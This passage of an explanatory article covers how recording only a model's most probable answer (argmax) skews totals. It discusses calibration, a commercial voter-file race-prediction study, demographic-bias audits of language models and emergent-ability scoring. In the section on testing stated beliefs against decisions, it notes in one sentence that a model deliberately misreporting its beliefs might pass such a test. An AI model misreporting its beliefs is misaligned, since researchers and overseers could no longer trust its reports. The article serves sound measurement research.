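# How argmax and categorical answers distort aggregate measures of AI model beliefs

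## What it means to measure a language model's beliefs

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word in a text is and writes by choosing among those words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. To find out what a model believes, which way it leans politically or how sure it is of its facts, researchers often ask it many questions, record one answer to each and add up the answers. Papers and news reports then present the totals as facts about the model.

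Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 similar yes-or-no questions, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 70% on each. If "yes" is the correct answer to 70 of them, the model's average probability exactly matches the share of correct answers that are "yes". But the researcher's software records only the more probable answer to each question, so it records "yes" 100 times, and a report may then describe the model as certain or as biased towards saying yes. The rule that turns a model's output into recorded data is called the readout. The readout here is argmax, which reports only the option with the highest probability. It produces a categorical answer, such as "yes" or "B", with no probability attached. Argmax turned an average probability of 70% into a recorded share of 100%. This 30-point difference is the discretization bias, defined as the share of items labelled with an option minus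 the average probability of that option.

### How a model produces an answer

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words, where "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The network outputs these probabilities, and a separate step called decoding chooses a word from them.

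Greedy decoding applies argmax at each step, always taking the most probable token. It would always continue with "all", even though the other three words have a combined probability of 0.56. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" would come up in about a third of runs. Sampling is more common for ordinary text because greedy decoding tends to produce generic, repetitive prose.

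A setting called temperature, written τ, adjusts how adventurous the sampling is. It divides each logit u before the softmax step:

pₖ = exp(uₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change. Lower values make the most likely token more likely, so the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1. High values make the probabilities more equal, and at τ = 100 each of the four words has a probability of 0.25.

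The same arithmetic applies to the 100 yes-or-no questions. The table below assumes that 70 of the correct answers are "yes" and that the model cannot tell which.

| Decoding rule | Expected "yes" answers | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy (argmax) | 100 | 70 |
| Sampling, τ = 0.5 | 84 | 64 |
| Sampling, τ = 1 | 70 | 58 |
| Sampling, τ = 2 | 60 | 54 |

The model is identical in all four rows. Sampling at temperature 1 gives the right total on average, but it produces 12 more wrong answers than greedy decoding. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) treats argmax as a decision function applied to a distribution. If the distribution is right, argmax makes the fewest errors of any decision function. It therefore suits an exam, where each answer earns a mark, but it can badly mislead a researcher who wants the total.

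Multiple-choice tests work the same way. The prompt lists the options and ends with a cue such as "Answer:", and the model assigns a probability to each of A, B, C and D. The evaluator then records one letter based on those probabilities. If the evaluator always takes the most probable letter, a model that gives 0.99 to B and a model that gives 0.40 to B and 0.20 to each of the others are both recorded as "B".

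Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which adds variation that the final letter does not show. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each chain of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the chains. The token probabilities at the last step therefore reflect only the doubt that remains after one particular chain of reasoning.

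Outside researchers often cannot see a model's token probabilities. In its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells programmers to remove the temperature and token-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning, and they cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. Researchers outside the company therefore have to study that model through its written replies, either by asking the same question many times or by asking it to state a probability.

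### Four quantities that reports run together

A credence is the probability that a model assigns, or that researchers treat it as assigning, to a claim. For example, a well-informed model's credence that astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969 should be close to 1. If a researcher puts this claim in a list with 199 others, some true and some false, the model's average credence over the list is the mean of the 200 probabilities.

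A model's credence that the Moon landings happened is different from its estimate of how many people believe they did. A model can have a credence of 0.99 and also estimate that about 85% of adults in a certain country would say the landings happened, and both can be correct. The 85% is an estimate of human opinion and doesn't express any doubt about the landings. The answers a model gives in use are a third quantity, and they depend on the decoding rule, the wording of the question and any role the user has set. A model playing a conspiracy theorist may deny the landings in every reply.

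These quantities need different checks. A researcher can check a model's credences against the truth of many claims, and its average credence against the proportion of those claims that are true. The researcher has to compare an estimate of public opinion with a survey, and look at actual replies to check the answers a model gives in use.

A model's answer probabilities are easiest to misinterpret on questions of opinion. If a model gives 60% to "agree" and 40% to "disagree" on a question about immigration, a paper could present the 60% as the strength of the model's view, as an estimate that 60% of people agree, or as the rate at which the model will tell users that it agrees, though that rate is 100% under greedy decoding.

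In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three open-weight models to answer questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, as a typical member of a given national group would. They measured each model's distribution over the answers both by having it write out a percentage for every option and by reading the probabilities of the option letters. The two methods gave different most likely answers on 37% of the questions. The letter probabilities were also far too concentrated. On a measure of spread, the human answers averaged 0.77, while the written percentages scored between 0.83 and 0.87 and the letter probabilities between 0.17 and 0.51. Liu and colleagues call the written percentages the model's knowledge of a group and the letter probabilities its behavior. Written percentages that match a survey are therefore weak evidence of how the model would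 answer as a stand-in for a respondent.

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) found a similar split in older models with a simpler test. They told a model how strongly a coin was biased and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities of the tokens "H" and "T" were far from the bias stated in the prompt. When they asked the model to write down the distribution, or to write out a run of 30 flips, the proportions came much closer. An evaluator who saw only the token probabilities might have concluded that the model had failed to take in the bias.

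### Calibration and expected calibration error

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to claims match how often those claims are true. For example, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 70% are true. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so no single outcome can confirm or refute it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always has a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

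The usual summary figure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. On five of them its confidence is 0.9 and it gets all five right, so its accuracy is 1.0 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. On the other five its confidence is 0.6 and it gets two right, so its accuracy is 0.4 and the gap is 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

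Now suppose the evaluator kept only the ten categorical answers and treated each as certain. Confidence would be 1.0 on every question, and accuracy over the ten would be 0.7. Discarding the model's probabilities would therefore double its measured ECE to 0.30.

ECE has weaknesses too, and the same ten answers show two of them. If the evaluator uses one wide bin instead of two, average confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.70. The ECE falls to 0.05 because underconfidence on the first five questions partly cancels overconfidence on the rest. A model that gave a flat 0.7 to all ten answers would have an ECE of zero, even though its probabilities would not help separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. On this measure the original model does better than the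 flat one, with 0.145 against 0.21. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability.

Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for recent releases in nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Calibration also requires a question with a correct answer. No fact settles whether immigration should rise or fall, so a model's 60% for "agree" on such a question can't be well or badly calibrated as a credence. The 60% can still be right or wrong as an estimate of public opinion.

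### Whether models have beliefs at all

Some researchers object to using the word "belief" for language models. Murray Shanahan argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a bare language model generates statistically likely continuations of text, and that it makes no sense to ascribe beliefs to it. In Shanahan's view, the idea at least makes sense for a complete dialogue system built around a model, but such a system does not inhabit the world that human speakers share. In Jessica Hullman's satirical dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a speaker replaces "beliefs" with "subjective distributions", then "risk representations", then "pseudo-probability vectors", and the audience rejects every term. Hullman herself commented that decision theorists conventionally call such a probability distribution a belief distribution, regardless of its source.

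Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, understand credences as real mental states that help to explain behavior, and judge it plausible but unproven that language models have them. They are more sceptical about the ways of measuring them. One proposal equates a model's credence in a claim with the probability of the token "Yes" when someone asks whether the claim is true. The model could also answer "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so those probabilities need to be added. Some probability goes to irrelevant tokens, so the total for affirmative words has to be divided by the total for affirmative and negative words. That still leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "Yes" with a 12% chance of "probably". Rewording the question can change all of these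 probabilities.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed conditions that a model's internal states would have to meet to count as beliefs, and they accept that models may not meet them. A more modest definition is enough for measurement: a belief is a probability that a researcher can elicit from a model and test against outcomes or decisions. Researchers can test it against outcomes by measuring calibration, and against decisions by checking whether the model acts consistently with that probability.

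Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ran such a test on four medical diagnosis tasks. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate session, for a decision: diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has, the decision should add nothing about who is ill. It did add information for all four models on all four tasks. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and by about 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. As Yamin and colleagues point out, a pass would have meant only that the test had failed to refute the stated belief, and a model that deliberately misreported might pass too.

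Smolin and Wilder used more prompts per case, asking each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields (screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments, with 500 cases per field). Some prompts asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision given a cut-off, a penalty for each kind of error, or betting odds. The researchers inferred a single hidden number for each case from some of the responses and used it to predict the responses they had held back. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, one plain request for a probability recovered more than 90% of that predictive performance.

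Weaker models did much worse on both counts. They also tended to change their decisions when the same problem was presented as a bet instead of a cut-off, so a probability from a small or old model is a less reliable summary of how it will act. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all of these results and still deny that the hidden number is a belief. Their evidence also comes entirely from questions with factual answers, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, so it doesn't justify treating a model's "agree" on a question about immigration as a belief in the same sense.

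## How taking the most likely answer shifts a total

In the earlier example, all 100 questions had the same 70% probability of "yes". Most real lists mix questions where one answer has nearly all the probability with questions where the probability is split almost evenly, and the size of the shift depends on that mix.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, giving "yes" a probability of 0.9 on 500 of them, 0.6 on 300 and 0.2 on the other 200. Its average credence in "yes" is 67%, but argmax counts every probability above one half as a "yes", so the recorded share of "yes" answers is 80%. The discretization bias is +13 percentage points for "yes" and −13 for "no".

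| Probability of "yes" | Questions | "Yes" answers the probabilities imply | "Yes" answers under argmax | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 450 | 500 | +50 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 300 | +120 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 0 | −40 |
| All | 1,000 | 670 | 800 | +130 |

Most of the shift comes from the 300 questions on which the model is least sure. Each question at 0.6 adds 0.4 of a surplus "yes", while each question at 0.9 adds only 0.1. The questions at 0.2 pull the other way, because argmax drops all 40 of the "yes" answers that the probabilities imply there. In general, for N questions with probabilities pᵢ:

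bias = (1/N) × [sum of (1 − pᵢ) where argmax records "yes" − sum of pᵢ where it records "no"]

If the probabilities are calibrated, the two sums are also the expected numbers of wrong "yes" answers and wrong "no" answers. Here they are 170 and 40, and their difference is the surplus of 130. The total is right only if the two kinds of error are equal in number. For example, if a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.6 on 500 questions and 0.4 on another 500, argmax would give the right total of 50%, even though 400 of the 1,000 answers would be wrong.

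Asking more questions doesn't reduce the bias. If the researcher sampled one answer per question at temperature 1, chance would typically move the total about 1.2 points away from 67%. With 100,000 questions in the same proportions, that error would fall to about 0.1 points, but the argmax total would still be 80%.

### The lottery paradox

The philosopher Henry Kyburg described an extreme case in 1961. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Suppose it is rational to accept any claim with a probability above 0.99. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so it is rational to accept, for each ticket, the claim that it will lose. Together these claims imply that no ticket will win, which contradicts the fact that one will.

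Kyburg's puzzle concerns rational acceptance, but the same problem affects counts. Someone who forecasts each ticket by argmax will predict 1,000 losers and no winner, although the 1,000 probabilities of winning add up to exactly one. These forecasts are 99.9% accurate, but they miss the one winning ticket.

This bias can look negligible in percentage points even when it removes a rare answer from the results entirely. The undercount of winners is only 0.1% of all tickets, but it is 100% of the winning tickets.

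### Why calibrated probabilities still give biased counts

Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, proved a limit on how far argmax can shift a total. They consider a predictor that uses some information about each item, such as a person's name and address, to assign a probability to each of K possible labels. They compare the share of items that argmax assigns to a label with the average probability of that label. They assume the predictor is calibrated, which means its probabilities are right on average, so any difference comes from the labelling step.

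The theorem has three parts:

- **No information.** If the inputs reveal nothing about individual items, the predictor gives every item the same probabilities, equal to the overall share of each label. Argmax then gives every item the most common label. The bias towards that label is 1 minus its true share, the largest possible for a label with that share. The 100 questions at 70% and the lottery are both cases of this kind.
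- **Perfect prediction.** If the predictor always gives a probability of 1 to the correct label, argmax changes nothing and the bias is zero.
- **Everything in between.** The bias towards any label is at most the predictor's mean absolute error (MAE).

The paper defines the error on one item as 1 minus the probability the predictor gave to the correct label, and MAE is the average of these errors. MAE equals the expected share of wrong answers if each answer were sampled from the predictor's probabilities.

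For a calibrated yes-or-no question, "yes" is correct with probability p, and the error is then 1 − p. "No" is correct with probability 1 − p, and the error is then p. The expected error is therefore 2p(1 − p). In the example of 1,000 questions, this is 0.18 for the questions at 0.9, 0.48 for those at 0.6 and 0.32 for those at 0.2:

MAE = 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.298

The theorem limits the bias to 29.8 points, and the actual bias of 13 points is well inside that.

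Dong and colleagues prove the limit by transforming any calibrated predictor, step by step, into a worst case without ever reducing its bias. A shorter argument also works. Let m be the probability of the top label on some item. Recording that label adds a surplus of 1 − m to its count. The item's expected error is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. That sum is a weighted average of the probabilities, so it is at most m, and the expected error is at least 1 − m. Averaging over all items gives the theorem. In the example, the average of 1 − m is 21%, which lies between the actual bias of 13 points and the limit of 29.8.

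The shorter argument also covers undercounts. If a label loses on an item, its probability there was at most 1 − m, so that item can't lower the label's count by more than 1 − m. *Supplementary Material for “Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction”* gives a looser limit for undercounts, K − 1 times the MAE, and suggests that a tighter one should exist.

The bias can equal the MAE. Suppose a predictor gives "yes" a probability of 1 on 600 items and 0.5 on another 400, and the software resolves ties as "yes". The average credence is 80%, but the recorded share of "yes" answers is 100%. The bias and the MAE are both 20 points.

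However, a high MAE does not mean that the bias is large. The 1,000 questions, half at 0.6 and half at 0.4, have an MAE of 48% and no bias. The 2024 paper stated that even the best possible predictors "induce argmax bias" unless they make no errors. The journal version, *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2025), corrected this to "can induce".

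They also ran simulations with six labels, whose true shares ranged from one half to one thirty-second. The bias towards the most common label grew as the inputs became less informative. With the least informative inputs, argmax never assigned some of the rarer labels.

### Missing voters in a commercial database

Dong and colleagues tested the effect on a database of registered US voters that the political data company TargetSmart sells. Campaigns use such files to decide whom to contact, and academics use them to study who votes. Many states don't publish voters' race, so the company predicts it. For each person, the file contains a probability for each of five racial or ethnic groups and usually a single label chosen by argmax. The researchers analyzed 261,547,234 records from all 50 states and Washington, DC.

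In North Carolina they could check the labels, because voters there can state their race when they register. They compared the file with the self-reports of about 6.4 million people. The supplementary material gives the shares:

| Group | Self-reported | Average probability | Argmax labels | Discretization bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 71.4% | 74.4% | 78.9% | +4.5 |
| Black | 22.7% | 19.0% | 16.3% | −2.7 |
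| Hispanic | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% | −0.5 |
| Asian | 1.6% | 1.8% | 1.3% | −0.5 |
| Native American | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | −0.8 |

The abstract puts the undercount of Black voters at "28.2% points", but the figure is a relative shortfall. In the sample, 1,447,516 people described themselves as Black, and the labels missed over 400,000 of them, or 28.2%. Black voters make up only 22.7% of the electorate, so their share could not have fallen by 28.2 percentage points. As a share of all voters, the undercount is 6.4 points.

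Dong and colleagues split the 28.2% undercount into two parts. The company's model gave Black voters probabilities that were too low on average, and this miscalibration accounts for 16.3 percentage points, or about 236,000 Black voters. (By coincidence, argmax also labels 16.3% of voters as Black.) Argmax accounts for the other 11.9 points, or about 172,000 more, so better probabilities alone would not have fixed the count.

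For smaller groups, argmax turned overcounts into undercounts. The average probability overstated the number of Native American voters by 64%, but argmax understated it by about a third. For Asian voters, an 11% overcount became a 20% undercount.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 people a 65% probability of being white and a 30% probability of being Black. If the probabilities are right, about 30 of them are Black, but argmax labels all 100 as white. Such cases are common where a minority lives among a large majority, because the model's probabilities depend partly on location. In North Carolina, argmax overstated the white share of mostly white counties.

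In 48 of the 50 states, argmax also recorded a smaller share of voters of color than the company's own probabilities implied. The exceptions were Hawaii and New Mexico, along with Washington, DC. Argmax overstated the largest group in Hawaii (Asian voters) and in DC (Black voters). New Mexico was the only place where it understated the largest group. Most states have no self-reports to check against, so the 48-state result measures only discretization bias, not how far the labels in each state were from the truth.

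### Accurate labels and accurate totals

Argmax is one of several ways to turn probabilities into labels. Dong and colleagues compared it with three others:

- **A high cut-off** labels an item only if its top probability reaches a set level, such as 0.8, and leaves the rest blank.
- **Random sampling** draws each label according to the item's probabilities, like a language model at temperature 1.
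- **Joint matching** looks at all the items together. It fixes the number of each label to match the average probabilities, then assigns the labels so that as many as possible are likely to be correct.

On the 1,000 questions, joint matching has to record 670 "yes" answers. It gives "yes" to all 500 questions at 0.9 and to 170 of the 300 at 0.6, and "no" to the rest. The table shows how the four rules perform on this example and on the North Carolina voters.

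| Rule | "Yes" share, 1,000 questions | Correct answers, 1,000 questions | Black share, North Carolina | Correct labels, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 80% | 79% | 16.3% | 84.4% |
| Cut-off of 0.8 (labelled items only) | 71% | 87% | 8.0% | 92.8% |
| Random sampling | 67% | 70% | 19.0% | 77.6% |
| Joint matching | 67% | 76% | 19.0% | 84.1% |

The cut-off gives the most accurate labels but by far the worst count of Black voters. It left 32.1% of the North Carolina records blank, and the people who remained were those the model classified with high confidence, most of them white. A small change in the cut-off can also change a total a lot. On the 1,000 questions, a cut-off of 0.8 gives 71% "yes", which is closer to the average credence than the argmax share is. Raising it to 0.85 would leave only the questions at 0.9, and the recorded share would be 100%.

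Random sampling reproduces the average probabilities but mislabels more individuals. In North Carolina, it mislabeled 46.9% of Black voters, compared with 42.3% for argmax and 35.9% for joint matching.

Joint matching produced the same totals as sampling, and its accuracy was less than half a point lower than argmax's. It changes the labels of borderline cases, where argmax is often wrong, and uses only the probabilities that argmax uses. Solving the matching problem for millions of records takes a lot of computing, so the researchers solved it for about 10,000 and trained a simple classifier to imitate the result. The classifier agreed with the full solution on about 99% of labels.

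In a second theorem, Dong and colleagues show why sampling does worse than joint matching. Suppose one item has a 0.9 probability of "yes" and another has 0.2. Sampling will sometimes label the first "no" and the second "yes". Swapping the two labels would leave the total unchanged and make both more likely to be correct, but a rule that labels each item separately can't make such swaps. Even if the probabilities are exactly right, a joint rule can do better on accuracy and totals combined than any rule, other than argmax, that labels items separately.

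Joint matching reproduces any errors in the probabilities. The supplementary material reports a test of three publicly available models on about 4.2 million North Carolina voters. With one model, which was roughly calibrated for Black and white voters, argmax still undercounted Black voters, and its shares for all groups missed the self-reported shares by a combined 21.0 points, compared with 6.1 for joint matching. The other two models underestimated the number of white voters. Argmax shifts totals towards the majority, which partly cancelled this error, so its combined gaps were only 5.3 and 8.2 points, compared with 11.8 and 14.4 for joint matching. Removing discretization bias can therefore make a total less accurate. Dong and colleagues recommend measuring the two errors separately, and using the probabilities directly when a task doesn't require a label for each person.

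### Overcounting a majority without making a mistake

A classifier can overstate the majority class's share even if it makes the best possible decision on every item. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* for a simple case with two classes. Each item's measurements follow a bell curve within its class, and the two curves have the same spread but different centers. The classifier is given the curves and the true share of each class, and always picks the more probable class. This makes it Bayes-optimal, meaning no other classifier using the same measurements would make fewer errors on average.

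Its bias depends on only two numbers, the true share p of the larger class and the distance D between the centers, measured in standard deviations:

bias = 1 − p − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p/(1 − p))/D

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the larger class makes up 75% of items, the formula gives these results:

| Distance between the classes (D) | Share labelled as the larger class | Bias (points) |
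|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | +4 |
| 1 | 89% | +14 |
| 0.5 | 99% | +24 |

As the classes move closer together, the measurements become less useful for telling them apart, and the classifier relies more on which class is more common. At a distance of 0.5, very few items have measurements unusual enough for the classifier to choose the less common class. If both classes are equally common, the bias is zero at any distance. Leino and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real diabetes dataset, where 66% of people belonged to the larger class and the distance was 1.15. A classifier of this type overstated that class's share by 8 points, close to the 9 the formula gives.

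Since the classifier is already optimal, any change that reduces this bias also reduces its accuracy. Leino and colleagues distinguish this bias from an avoidable one. When training data are scarce, gradient descent, a common training method, tends to give too much weight to weakly informative features. If more of these features point towards one class, the model overpredicts that class even when both classes are equally common. In a network that labelled photographs of faces as attractive or not, removing the weak features cut the bias from 7.7 points to 0.2 and slightly improved accuracy.

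You can't tell from an inflated total which of these biases caused it. Leino and colleagues cite an image-labelling system trained on pictures in which the cook was twice as likely to be a woman as a man. The system was five times as likely to label the cook a woman as a man. Either argmax applied to accurate probabilities or a badly trained model could have produced that result.

### What carries over to language models

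The basic arithmetic applies to any readout that keeps only the top option. Researchers measure discretization bias by comparing recorded answers with the model's own probabilities, so they do not need to know the correct answers or assume that the model is calibrated. They can therefore measure it even for questions of opinion.

The limit based on 1 − m carries over for the same reason. Argmax can shift any option's share by at most the average probability the model gives to options other than its top one, which a researcher can calculate from the token probabilities. For example, if a model gives at least 0.98 to one letter on every question, argmax can't shift a total by more than two percentage points. The limit based on MAE is harder to use because it requires calibrated probabilities and questions with correct answers.

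This check can also show when argmax is not the main problem. If the option-letter probabilities are as concentrated as those Liu and colleagues measured, replacing argmax with average credences might barely change the total, even when the total is far from the survey result. Most of the error would then come from the probabilities themselves, as more than half of it did for Black voters in North Carolina.

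The voter study could separate the two sources of error because people had reported their own race. There is no such record of a model's opinions, so a researcher can measure how far argmax moved the total but not how far off the probabilities were.

A voter file also contains one set of probabilities per person, while a language model can give different ones each time it reasons about a question. Suppose a model's probability of "yes" averages 0.7 over many chains of reasoning. If every chain ends at 0.7, argmax records "yes" every time. If 70% of the chains end near 1 and the rest end near 0, argmax records "yes" in about 70% of runs, and the bias almost disappears. Discretization bias measured without reasoning may therefore not apply to the same model when it reasons.

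The total also depends on which questions researchers ask and how they word them. If a model has a credence of 0.7 in each of 100 similar claims and the researcher asks about all of them directly, argmax records 100% "yes". If the researcher rewords half of them as their opposites, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on 50 questions and 0.3 on the other 50. Argmax then records 50% "yes", which equals the average probability of "yes", so the bias appears to be zero. But the recorded answers still support the original claim in all 100 cases, so balancing a questionnaire can hide the distortion in the count of "yes" answers without removing it from the count of positions.

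Sampling is an easy way to avoid the bias in principle, but common settings bring some of it back. Language models often use top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable options. Dong and colleagues applied it with k = 2 to the North Carolina voters. The Native American label often ranked third or lower, so only 0.7% of voters received it, although its average probability was 1.3%. A temperature below 1 has a similar effect.

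Joint matching is less useful for language models. A model that answers users one at a time can't coordinate its answers across conversations to produce a correct total, and giving each user the most probable answer may well be the right choice. A researcher who has the probabilities for a list of questions can average them without assigning labels.

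## How cut-offs exaggerate, hide or invent gaps and jumps

Many published claims compare two totals. For example, a model may approve more loans for one group of applicants than for another, or a new version may pass a test that the old one failed. The recorded gap equals the gap in average credence plus the difference between the two totals' discretization biases, so the biases cancel only if they are equal.

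### How many items lie near the cut-off

On yes-or-no questions, the share of "yes" answers that argmax records is the share of items with a credence above the cut-off of 0.5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes test scores in the same way. If Z is a model's underlying score on a task and τ is the threshold for success, the benchmark reports

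A = P(Z > τ)

This formula counts how often the score clears the threshold, regardless of the margin. The table shows how this can affect a comparison between two groups of items. Gaps are in percentage points, group B minus group A.

| Credences in group A | Credences in group B | Gap in average credence | Recorded gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 on every item | 0.52 on every item | +4 | +100 |
| 0.6 on every item | 0.9 on every item | +30 | 0 |
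| 0.6 on every item | 0.9 on half, 0.3 on half | 0 | −50 |
| 0.55 on every item | 0.95 on 80%, 0.05 on 20% | +22 | −20 |

If every credence is 0.48 in one group and 0.52 in another, argmax records 0% "yes" for the first group and 100% for the second, because the credences fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. If the credences are 0.6 and 0.9 instead, argmax hides the gap by recording 100% for both groups. Argmax can also create a gap between groups with the same average credence if the credences in one group vary more, and it can reverse a gap.

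Suppose every credence in group B is four points higher than the matching credence in group A. With a cut-off of 0.50, only items with credences between 0.46 and 0.50 in group A can cross it, so the recorded gap is the share of items in that band. If credences are spread evenly over the range, about 4% of items lie there, and the recorded gap is close to the true one. If 30% of items lie there, the recorded gap is 30 points, and if none do, it is zero.

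### Tests that swap a name or attribute

Researchers often test for demographic bias by changing one detail of a text, such as an applicant's name or background, and comparing the model's answers. If they record only "yes" or "no", they count how often the change flips the answer.

Suppose a different name raises the probability of "yes" by 0.04 on each of 100 loan applications. If the original probability is 0.85 on every application, no answer changes, and a test that compares only the yes/no answers would show no bias. If the original probability is 0.48, all 100 answers change from "no" to "yes", even though the name has the same effect on the probabilities.

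Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, avoided this problem by recording the probability of "yes" instead of the answer. They gave two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, 70 templates asking for decisions such as whether to approve a mortgage or grant parole, and varied the person's age, gender and cultural background. The templates were meant to be balanced, with arguments on both sides, but many drew a near-certain "yes" or "no" regardless of who the person was. Huijzer and Chen therefore reported results both for all 70 templates and for only those with an average "yes" probability between 5% and 95%. The table gives the gap between the most and least favored backgrounds when the prompt stated the background outright.

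| Model and language | Gap, all 70 templates (points) | Templates between 5% and 95% | Gap on those templates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, English | 4.38 | 29 | 9.63 |
| GPT-3.5, Dutch | 5.56 | 19 | 16.29 |
| GPT-4o, English | 2.61 | 18 | 10.22 |
| GPT-4o, Dutch | 3.70 | 10 | 19.48 |

For GPT-4o in Dutch, the gap in favor of African-American over European-American people rose from 3.70 points across all 70 templates to 19.48 points across the ten remaining ones. Every template has equal weight, so those ten account for about three quarters of the original gap. For GPT-4o in English, the 18 remaining templates account for the whole gap.

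Both figures are correct, but the 3.70 points measure how much background matters across this list of requests, while the 19.48 points measure how much it matters when the model is undecided. The larger figure is less certain because it rests on only ten templates, and treating it as an average over all requests would be misleading.

Argmax could have widened the gap between the groups further. On the ten templates, the average probability of "yes" was about 38% for European-American people and 57% for African-American people. If every template had exactly these probabilities, recording only the top answer would give 0% approval for the first group and 100% for the second.

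Probabilities near 0 or 1 can also hide an effect. Huijzer and Chen fitted a regression to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". For GPT-4o in Dutch, describing someone as African-American instead of European-American added 0.407 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 1.5. That would raise a probability of 45% to 55%, flipping the answer from "no" to "yes". It would also raise 30% to 39% and 98% to 98.7%, but neither answer would flip. A researcher who counts flips would find a bias only in the first case, and one who averages probabilities would see a change of only 0.7 percentage points at 98%.

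Newer models show the same dependence on the base case. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, transcripts of invented emergency calls and asked them to choose one of five priority levels, from no police response to an immediate specialized one. The two transcripts in each of the 15 pairs differed only in a demographic detail, such as Islamic dress, the sex of the person involved or a description of the suspect as a Black man. Each model classified every transcript 30 times in each of two languages, for a total of 19,800 classifications across all models.

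Six of the pairs described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation. Changing the detail shifted the average priority in those calls by only 0.015 levels, ignoring direction. The other nine described ambiguous situations, such as someone loitering near a monument, where the average shift was 0.207 levels. All 34 combinations of model, scenario and language that shifted by at least half a level came from the ambiguous calls.

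Guey and colleagues conclude that bias arises where the content of a call leaves the priority open. That is a fair description of the models' decisions, and it matters to anyone who might deploy them. But the cut-off model predicts the same pattern even if the demographic detail shifts the underlying scores equally in every call, because only ambiguous calls have scores close enough to a boundary for a small shift to change the priority level. We can't tell from the labels whether the detail had no effect on the clear calls or an effect too small to change their priority level.

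The size of a shift in levels is also a poor guide to the change in probability. In one loitering scenario, mentioning Islamic dress lowered Claude's average priority by 1.667 levels in English. If a model gives a probability of 0.41 to one level and 0.39 to a level two steps lower, moving just over one percentage point from the first to the second lowers the recorded answer by two levels.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

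Comparisons between models of different sizes have the same problem. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" that are absent in small models but present in larger ones, and that cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the small models. These abilities worried safety researchers because a larger model might acquire a dangerous one without warning.

Some scoring rules turn steady progress into such a jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

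| Probability that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
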